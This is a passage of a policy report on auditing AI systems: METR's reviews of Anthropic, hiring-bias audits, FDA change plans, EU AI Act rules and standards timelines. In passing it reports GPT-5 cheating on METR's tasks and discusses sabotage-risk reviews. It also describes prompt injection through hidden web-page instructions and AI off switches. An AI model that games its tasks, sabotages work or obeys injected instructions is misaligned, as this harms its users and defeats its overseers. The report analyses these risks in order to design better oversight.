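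That judgement mattered because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team was not unanimous. A second evaluator with the same material might have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5. Nobody has tried, so the result's reproducibility is unknown, and the same gap limits confidence in red-team exercises. Reports of the finding also leave out much of the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, without mentioning that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks.

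### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

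The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate but understated what the company knew. A reader would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below its threshold, when the private figures gave little indication of which side it was on. Only someone with both versions could have noticed this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

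Better data might not have settled the matter, because the threshold is hard to apply. Two competent auditors could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. The threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the index gained 10 points a year on average over that period but 13 a year in its best stretch, a present rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but less than 1.5 times the best. Anthropic had also progressed relatively slowly just before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

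In early November the company warned in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had.

Anthropic also sets the threshold and can change it. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the update, but a series of audits does not show a trend if the company can change the threshold between them.

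### One evaluator, several sets of terms

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's work show what an outsider with some access can catch. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

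METR found that the report's conclusion was correct but inadequately supported. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, had shown that the model could not do research in key areas. A certificate that records only "pass" or "fail" would not show that the report's support for its conclusion was inadequate. This matters for the next model, because a company that reached a correct answer on weak evidence may reach a wrong one next time. METR had also complained that the argument overlooked a large speed-up short of full automation, which METR went on to measure in the autumn.

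METR published both its original review and a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what the company changed in response. But the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the evaluators did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

Other developers have let METR in too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against them. Before that, OpenAI had answered METR's checklist about GPT-5, and an AI monitor that read the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating on METR's tasks. The terms have varied a good deal, even at one company within three months:

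| Assessment | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit; METR signed off the final wording |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report, October 2026 | The internal report alone | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
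| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

The first row comes from METR's summary (2026) and the second from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. It would fall short of even the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, which includes access to the model and interviews with staff. The headline "METR reviews Anthropic" could still describe any of the three.

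Any of the three audits might have failed against a company determined to deceive. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether two earlier models might sabotage work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Although METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts, it warned that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

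In October 2026 Anthropic began to give METR access more like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and lists criteria for evaluators, such as holding no equity in the company they evaluate. METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, the one every certifier has with its client. Another conflict remains because an evaluator whose work depends on access has a reason not to annoy the company that grants it.

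### New York City's hiring law

The METR assessments were voluntary, but New York City requires bias audits of automated tools used for hiring or promotion. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

Unlike most AI standards, the city's rules specify a calculation. The auditor works out the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of these, then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 300 men and 60 of 200 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

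American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.4, and comply with the audit requirement, although it might face a lawsuit under other laws. The ratio in the example is also imprecise because there are so few applicants. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.97, so the same tool's ratio might well be on the other side of 0.8 next year even if the tool hasn't changed.

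The choice of data can affect the ratio more than chance does. The rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' records, as long as it contributes its own data if it has any. If a second employer used the same tool and selected 160 of 400 men and 160 of 400 women, the two employers together would have selected 40% of the men and about 37% of the women. The ratio would rise to 0.92, although women at the first employer would be no better off. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, since a tool that chose at random would score close to 1.

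For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true.

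Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer that got a bad result also had good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply to it. The published audits are therefore a poor sample of the tools in use.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published its findings on how the city enforced the law. The city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, although rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, let alone how it ranked others. It had received two complaints in about two years.

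The question of scope is even harder for a general assistant. If a manager pastes fifty résumés into one and asks for the best five, the manager is using it as a hiring tool, though it wasn't sold as one. Whether the law applies depends on how much weight the manager gives the answer, which no test of the assistant could reveal. Another weakness is that the rules require a new audit every year, not whenever there is a new version of the model.

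### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on the company's compliance with each duty in the Act. The company later publishes the report.

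Many of the duties in the EU's Digital Services Act have no numerical threshold. A platform must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but the Act sets no deadline that an auditor could use to judge whether three days is timely. Platforms must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society.

The European Commission's rules for these audits address the gap by requiring the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who finds the platform compliant but has remarks about those benchmarks can give a positive opinion with comments. In the first reports, which most of the platforms published in late 2024, auditors noted the lack of established benchmarks and relied largely on the companies' own definitions.

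Suppose one platform defines "timely" as 24 hours and handles 85% of reports within that time, short of its own 95% target. Another allows itself a week and nearly always meets that deadline. The first could receive a negative opinion and the second a positive one, although the first is much faster. The two email assistants under ISO/IEC 42001 raised the same problem, but here the audit is compulsory and the criterion is supposed to be the law.

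The auditor can object to a benchmark that is plainly too lax, and disclosing the benchmark is useful in itself. After a few rounds of audits, regulators could compare the benchmarks that platforms have chosen and make the better ones a common requirement. This will work only if the reports state the benchmarks in comparable terms, such as hours and percentages.

### Gathering evidence before setting criteria

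It may be too early to expect fixed criteria for the most capable systems. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and looking for evidence in many ways. Shared standards could follow once companies and outsiders understand what each developer is doing and how well it works.

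On this view, METR was right to begin its investigation of Anthropic with a question instead of a checklist. A checklist written in 2025 might have included a question about whether the company had fully automated its research, and the correct answer would have been no. However, this approach makes each investigation a one-off. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

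Cotra's proposal also depends on publishing the evidence. Publication would let competitors copy what works, scientists outside the industry take part, and everyone judge how good the evaluators are. Cotra's example is METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR withheld its prompts and code but explained its methods, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as METR could.

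The Anthropic assessment was published six weeks after Cotra's argument, without most of its best evidence. If METR repeated the exercise at another developer and arrived at 1.5, readers would need the same index, the same earlier period and the same rule for counting unreleased models to tell whether that company was really accelerating less. METR could ask for all of these. Readers would also need to know that the hidden evidence carried similar weight in both judgements, which only METR could tell them.

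## How existing rules approve products that change after approval

Assessors of a changing AI system have to decide which changes require a new assessment. Regulators already make this decision for medical devices and cars. In one approach, the manufacturer describes future changes and the tests each must pass, and the regulator approves this description together with the product. This works well when the manufacturer can say what the product is for.

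### FDA's change plans for medical AI

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For an AI device, this could mean a new application after every retraining. If FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan with the original device, the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, about two years before Congress formally authorised them.

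FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, from August 2025, recommends the same three.

The first part describes the changes, which FDA recommends limiting to a small number of specific ones that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital will get its own.

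The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device, because small losses can add up over several updates. If each update were allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the version before it, the fifth could be ten points less sensitive than the device FDA authorised. The manufacturer does not release a version that fails for reasons connected with the plan, and it records the failure.

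The third part is an impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

The guidance is only a recommendation, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action, including seizure of its devices.

### What falls outside a plan

FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices, including these three:

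| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | The retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to add this to the device's stated uses |
| Software that analyses skin lesions for primary care staff | The software works on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | The software uses a heat-sensing camera, or gives its analysis directly to patients |
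| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining improves the settings for patients with one condition | The manufacturer makes the same change but judges the results against a different reference from the one in the protocol |

The hospital monitor is the closest parallel to general AI, because its new ability was a by-product of permitted retraining. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can promote that ability, but users of a general assistant can discover a new ability and rely on it even if the developer never promotes it.

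*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that the 2025 guidance gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Developers of general assistants regularly replace their models.

Few manufacturers have used these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Of these plans, 90% reported a list of changes, 83% a modification protocol and 72% an impact assessment. These figures do not show which kinds of change the plans allowed. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has identified. Some manufacturers may also not intend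 to change their models much.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, is one device that has changed under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developer also had to ensure that no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and to show that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

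### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. These systems need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

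Changes that the provider defined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* compares this exemption with FDA's plans but notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. One provider might write "periodic retraining on new data" and another might write ten pages of pass marks, and neither could be sure of satisfying a regulator.

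A customer that deploys someone else's AI system also takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system or uses it for a high-risk purpose (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A firm that sets up a general assistant to rank job applicants could therefore legally become the provider of a hiring system.

The Act also requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider of a high-risk system collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies. This could amount to a continuous first-party audit, since the provider judges the data against the Act's requirements, although the Act doesn't fix how often it must do so. The provider must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner if somebody has died.

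None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, postponed them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the postponement for buying time without fixing the Act's problems. The dates below take account of the amendment and use the new deadlines that Mills reports, including in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

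| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency rules, including telling people when they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover |

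Regulators therefore have no record of deciding which changes are substantial under the Act, and auditors cannot yet learn from their decisions.

### When a general-purpose model changes

A general assistant is not automatically high-risk, but the model behind it falls under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, another company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of the modified version, and responsible for it, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁵.

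This rule is simple to apply when the figures are known, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Developers can remove a model's safety behaviour with far less additional training, and giving it a new tool may take no training at all. The guidelines also treat a developer's own later training as part of the same model, so twelve monthly updates could legally count as one model even if the last behaves quite differently from the first.

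The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, comes closer to a rule about behaviour. Signing it is voluntary. For models that could pose the most serious risks, a signatory writes a report that explains why those risks are acceptable and under what conditions the explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the explanation. Examples include:

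- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance after further training or access to new tools;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate, or much better methods of testing.

If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change in the EU. For its most capable models, it also updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance. These points can depend on time, computing power or who has access to the model.

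Besides new model versions, these triggers would cover the addition of a tool and even a change in users' behaviour that the developer did not cause. But the Code sets no numerical threshold for "material", and the developer makes the first judgement. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users to have subtle effects, so it might well have decided that a similar update did not need a new assessment.

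Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to challenge such decisions. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories can use the Code, which is not law, to show that they comply with the Act.

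### Cars that change overnight

UN Regulation 156, which the EU and Japan apply, covers software updates for road vehicles. A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its update management system, valid for up to three years. Before each update, it must also check whether the new software affects anything the vehicle's approval covers, such as the brakes. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority. This process certificate doesn't replace product approval, although buyers might assume that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does.

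The regulation also provides for a number that identifies the software relevant to a vehicle's approval. An inspector can read it to check whether the vehicle is running approved software. An equivalent number for an AI assistant would have to cover the system prompt, filters, tools and permissions as well as the weights.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, uses a safety case that the company keeps up to date. The company attaches measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in the safety case. For example, a company might claim that its delivery robot comes within half a metre of a pedestrian no more than once in 10,000 kilometres. If data from the streets show one such approach every 2,000 kilometres, the claim is false, and the company has to correct the robot or the safety case. This could happen without any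 change to the software, for instance because a new school has opened on the route. The company chooses and justifies most of its own pass marks, so two safety cases can be hard to compare.

### A change plan for an X-ray classifier

Suppose a company sells a classifier that flags possible pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays, for a doctor to confirm. It finds 90% of cases and works with three makes of scanner. The company wants to retrain it once a year and add more scanners. A much shortened plan might contain the following:

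1. **Changes.** The company will retrain the same type of model on new X-rays and add scanners that meet a stated image specification. A person will approve each update, and every hospital will receive the same one.
2. **Protocol.** The company will test each version on X-rays from 1,000 adults with pneumonia and 2,000 without, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. Two radiologists will establish the correct answers, and a third will settle disagreements. The lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity must be above 88%, and the classifier must wrongly flag no more than 15% of the patients without pneumonia. The company will also compare results by age, sex and scanner with those of the original and previous versions.
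3. **Impact.** A missed case could delay treatment, and a false alarm could waste a doctor's time. The company will test retraining and new scanners together as well as separately.

A retrained version that found 910 of the 1,000 cases would pass the sensitivity test because its interval would begin at about 89%, while one that found 895 would fail. If the company wanted to read children's X-rays or send results directly to patients, it would need a new authorisation.

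FDA could approve such a plan without knowing what next year's model will look like, because it knows what the model will be for and can judge whether these tests and pass marks suit that use.

### The same plan for a general assistant

Suppose a developer wants to give a general assistant a web browser that is logged in to the user's accounts. The assistant can already write, search the web and send email. The developer can easily describe the change as a new tool for all paying customers from 1 March, and can plan a gradual release and a way to switch the browser off.

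The plan fails at the performance test in the second part. FDA recommends test data that represent the intended users and surroundings, but people could use this browser for almost anything. The developer can test train bookings and grocery orders, but it cannot draw a representative sample without a defined set of uses. It also cannot choose one pass mark, because a customer might tolerate one wrong order in 100 when buying groceries but not when buying shares. Samples of real use would help, but the developer can collect them only after release, and they would cover only what people had tried so far.

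The impact assessment then fails too, because the harm from a mistake depends on how the assistant is used. Tools also interact. If the assistant already had ten tools, the browser could be combined with one or more of them in 1,023 ways. Many of these combinations would be harmless, but a browser and an email account together can leak information that neither could leak alone.

FDA requires changes to stay within a product's intended use, but this doesn't effectively limit changes to a general assistant. If the intended use is "help with any task", nothing falls outside it. If the developer lists fifty tasks instead, customers will soon use the assistant for others. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that FDA has identified uncertain limits on intended use as a risk even for medical devices that use generative AI.

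### What could replace a list of uses

FDA is considering testing generative AI medical devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors. It published the idea in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that nobody tests doctors on every situation they might meet, so a device that accepts open-ended questions could also take a test of general competence. The manufacturer would test the finished device instead of the foundation model alone. The proposed tests include checking whether the device stays within its scope, notices errors in its tools and asks a person before doing something irreversible. The manufacturer would repeat the tests after a change.

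An exam of this kind still needs pass marks. Lenz (2026) objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that, for devices whose outputs vary, FDA does not explain how to develop the requirements that acceptance criteria would be based on. Exams work for doctors partly because a person who does well on one medical problem will probably do well on similar ones. AI abilities can be less even, as METR's results on different kinds of task showed.

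FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers that had proposed this in 2024, argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. Lenz reports that FDA has been reluctant to make such exchanges. For the browser, this would be reasonable only for mistakes that the developer could notice quickly and reverse. For example, the developer could refund a mistaken grocery order but could not take back a confidential file once it had been shared.

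FDA has not settled how to treat new tools either. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is asking whether external tools and fewer opportunities for human review call for additional evaluation. Updates to another company's foundation model are also an open question. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as ways for a device maker to detect and respond to these updates.

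Capability thresholds could replace part of the missing performance test. The developer would test the assistant with its browser for specified dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a practice computer network. If the assistant scored above a set threshold, the change would fall outside the plan. This test doesn't require a list of ordinary uses, but testers can miss an ability the assistant has, and the test wouldn't measure whether the assistant pays the right bill.

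Limits on permissions cover more of the everyday risk. Nobody can list everything people might do with a browser, but the developer can list the actions that its software will allow. FDA has already cleared a medical device with a comparable division. According to Innolitics, UpDoc's device, cleared in December 2025, has a language model for the conversation but a fixed protocol underneath. A revised plan for the assistant might look like this:

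| Part of the plan | X-ray classifier | Assistant with a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Yearly retraining and more scanners | More approved shopping sites; a spending limit that can rise from €50 to €100 a day |
| Fixed limits | Adult chest X-rays, with a doctor to confirm | No banking sites, and no purchase without the user's confirmation |
| Test | 3,000 X-rays kept out of training | 10,000 attempts to make the assistant break its limits, some through instructions hidden in web pages; tests for dangerous capabilities |
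| Pass mark | Set figures for missed cases and false alarms | No broken limits and no capability threshold crossed |
| Impact | Harm from missed cases and false alarms | Greatest possible spending, and leaks through other tools |
| New assessment | Children's X-rays, or results sent directly to patients | Access to banking sites, purchases without confirmation, or another new tool |

The spending limit makes part of the impact assessment possible again. If 10,000 customers use the browser and a fault affects all of them for a day, the assistant can spend at most €500,000, whatever they were using it for. At the higher limit, it can spend at most €1 million, and the regulator can decide in advance whether to allow that.

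An assistant can still do harm with actions it is permitted to take. A web page might contain hidden instructions to email the user's private files to a stranger, and the assistant may be allowed both to read the page and to send email. The developer would have to restrict the combination, for example by blocking emails to new addresses after the assistant has read an unfamiliar page. Users may also confirm purchases out of habit without checking them.

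The limits are also only as secure as the software that enforces them. A model that is better at finding security flaws might get around restrictions that contained the old one. The developer should therefore test the restrictions again, by trying to break them, whenever it installs a more capable model, even if the permissions are the same.

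## What experts ask for and how fast standards committees deliver

Researchers at the Millennium Project, an international network that studies the future, assumed that AGI audits would have to be continuous. Their *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) collects the views of 55 experts and thought leaders from the United States, China, Europe, Canada and Russia. One of the 22 questions, about continuous audits, was how "audit values" would be addressed. The phrase is vague, and the experts interpreted it differently.

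Irakli Beridze, of the UN's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, wrote that a new international organisation for governing AGI would have to certify the audit system and that member states would have to trust it, but no such organisation exists.

Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, wanted auditors to examine how people use an AI system rather than the technology or research behind it. Rossi argued that restricting research could make it harder to learn how to align AI with human values. This advice suits a hiring tool better than a general assistant with a browser, because nobody can list all the assistant's uses.

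Ben Goertzel, chief executive of SingularityNET, saw no practical obstacle to continuous auditing. He considered it a technical problem but "not an incredibly hard" one, and his company TrueAGI was already working on it. Later research partly supports his view. Detecting that a model has changed can cost a few cents a year, but nobody has an equally cheap way to decide whether the change made the model dangerous.

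An anonymous respondent from the Russian Academy of Science thought that methods for validating machine-learning models would also work for AGI. Tests already exist for bias, inaccuracy and critical shifts in data or outputs, and independent centres around the world could run them. But most of these tests need a known right answer or an agreed limit, which a general assistant often lacks. David Kelley of AGI Lab replied that AGI systems should be free to develop their own values, which would leave an auditor with nothing to check them against.

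### How a wider panel rated the proposals

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) asked a larger group to rate 41 proposals on a scale up to 10. It used a real-time Delphi, an online survey in which participants can read one another's comments and revise their answers until the deadline. The survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 gave at least one answer.

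| Proposal | Share rating it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| Built-in audit software that pauses an AGI after unexpected or unwanted behaviour and triggers an evaluation | 55% |
| Proof of alignment with agreed principles and standards, such as those of ISO and IEEE | 50% |
| Unscheduled inspections and tests by authorised third parties | 47% |
| National licensing that includes continuous audits | 44% |
| Software embedded in every AGI for continuous real-time auditing | 29% |

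Participants were keener on a human-controlled off switch that no AGI can disable (75%) and on proof of safety in the initial audit (57%) than on continuous audits. This doesn't mean most of them opposed continuous audits, because a rating of 8 out of 10 counts the same as a 1 in these figures. One participant called several proposals sound but gave two of them an 8 because of doubts that the UN could implement them.

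Participants' views of the UN may have affected other ratings too. Four of the five proposals in the table came up in questions about a future UN agency that would certify national licences. The exception, the pausing software, got the highest rating. A participant who liked inspections but distrusted the UN could not separate those views in a numerical rating.

The idea for the pausing software may also have come partly from ChatGPT. In 2023, the Millennium Project printed an answer from ChatGPT alongside the experts' answers. That answer proposed a continuous audit system that could pause an AGI after something unexpected and find out why it had failed. The later proposal uses very similar wording.

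### Audits by whom, and proof of what

In the comments, one participant approved of continuous audits as an aim but gave them an average score, asking who would do them and which organisation is "a truly impartial judge". Another couldn't see what would count as proof of alignment, since people can't establish it even with one another. A participant who thought "safety" was too vague to prove suggested starting with red lines, such as a ban on self-replication, and requiring formal proofs that a system doesn't cross them.

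ISO/IEC's draft amendment on generative AI describes AI alignment as an "endeavour" to match a system's use and outcomes with human values and expectations. An auditor could confirm that a company is making this effort, but the description includes no criterion for judging whether it has succeeded.

One objection to embedded auditing software was that it would do little about developers who ignore the law. One participant thought real-time monitoring would be very difficult to introduce in democratic countries, and others warned that attackers could exploit an off switch and that stopping an AGI mid-task might itself do damage. Despite these objections and the 29% rating, the Millennium Project included embedded real-time auditing in its recommendations to developers.

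The Millennium Project's branches and contacts recruited the panel, deliberately looking beyond AI experts to politicians, lawyers, diplomats, futurists and philosophers. Those who were interested chose to answer, so the panel was not a sample of any definite group. The researchers also published percentages without the number of people behind each one. They counted 2,109 answers in all, including written comments. If every rating counts as an answer, the 41 proposals and five models of global governance had at most about 46 ratings each, on average. The gap between 50% and 44% would then be about three people.

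The survey also defined AGI as a system that can edit its own code and act autonomously, a much narrower category than SC 42's general AI. Its results are a useful list of what interested people hoped for and worried about in 2023, but they are weak evidence of which kind of audit would work.

### What working auditors lacked

People who audited AI for a living had more basic complaints. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies. The researchers also catalogued 390 AI audit tools, finishing their search in September 2023.

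Nearly half of the tools helped people find, write or manage standards. Many were statements of principle, and only 8% of this group included code or data. Auditors still wanted clearer standards. One was worried by policymakers' enthusiasm for audits because the metrics and benchmarks were so unclear, and asked, "What are we auditing for?" Others found existing frameworks too vague and too focused on fairness, with little about privacy or explaining a system's decisions. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners in which only 7% used a standardised framework for their whole audit.

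The other common complaint was limited access. An auditor at a civil society group said that companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about their technology. A journalist thought inside access mattered less, having learned more by analysing a system's outputs from outside.

Ojewale and colleagues found their first interviewees through their professional networks, and all the interviews took place in North America or Europe. The interviews predate ISO/IEC 42001 audits and most work on auditing frontier models. Committees have since published many of the standards these auditors lacked, but few of the metrics.

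### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC take a document through six stages:

1. **Proposal.** The committee's national members vote on whether to start the project.
2. **Preparation.** A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. **Committee.** The committee's members comment on the draft and try to reach consensus.
4. **Enquiry.** National bodies vote and comment for 12 weeks.
5. **Approval.** They vote on a final text. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes.
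6. **Publication.**

Each ISO project has a stage code that shows its progress. For example, 10.60 means voting on the proposal has closed, and 40.60 means the enquiry vote has closed. ISO's standard timetables run for 18, 24 or 36 months.

An IEEE standard starts with a project authorisation request, which the IEEE standards board must approve. A working group then normally has up to four years to finish. A separate group of interested people votes on the draft. At least 75% of them must return their ballots, and 75% of those voting yes or no must approve it. The working group considers the comments, holds another ballot on any substantial changes, and sends the result to the board. IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, took just over five years, from December 2016 to March 2022.

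The generative AI amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 should be an easy case, because it mostly adds definitions and sets no thresholds. ISO/IEC began the project in May 2024. National bodies voted on the 12-page draft from 25 August to 17 November 2025, and ISO/IEC forecasts publication on 17 March 2027, 34 months after the project began. On that schedule, the official AI vocabulary will first include "large language model" more than four years after people started using ChatGPT.

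ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI, is at an earlier stage. Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*. Ten months later, SC 42 considered the project at its plenary in Singapore. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) notes that international standards usually go through several years of review and ballots.

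METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, they will double ten times during a three-year standards project, roughly a thousandfold increase. The exact figure is too uncertain to plan around, but a committee that chose its test tasks at the proposal stage would probably publish a test that every leading model could pass. ARC-AGI-3, for example, went from nearly unsolved to a perfect score in eight months.

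Slow procedures do less harm to the parts of a standard that don't depend on what models can do. A definition of "material change", a rule for keeping logs or a method for timing a pause button might still be sound after ten doublings. The long comment periods also give people outside the working group time to discover that a rule is unworkable or favours one company.

### Europe's late standards

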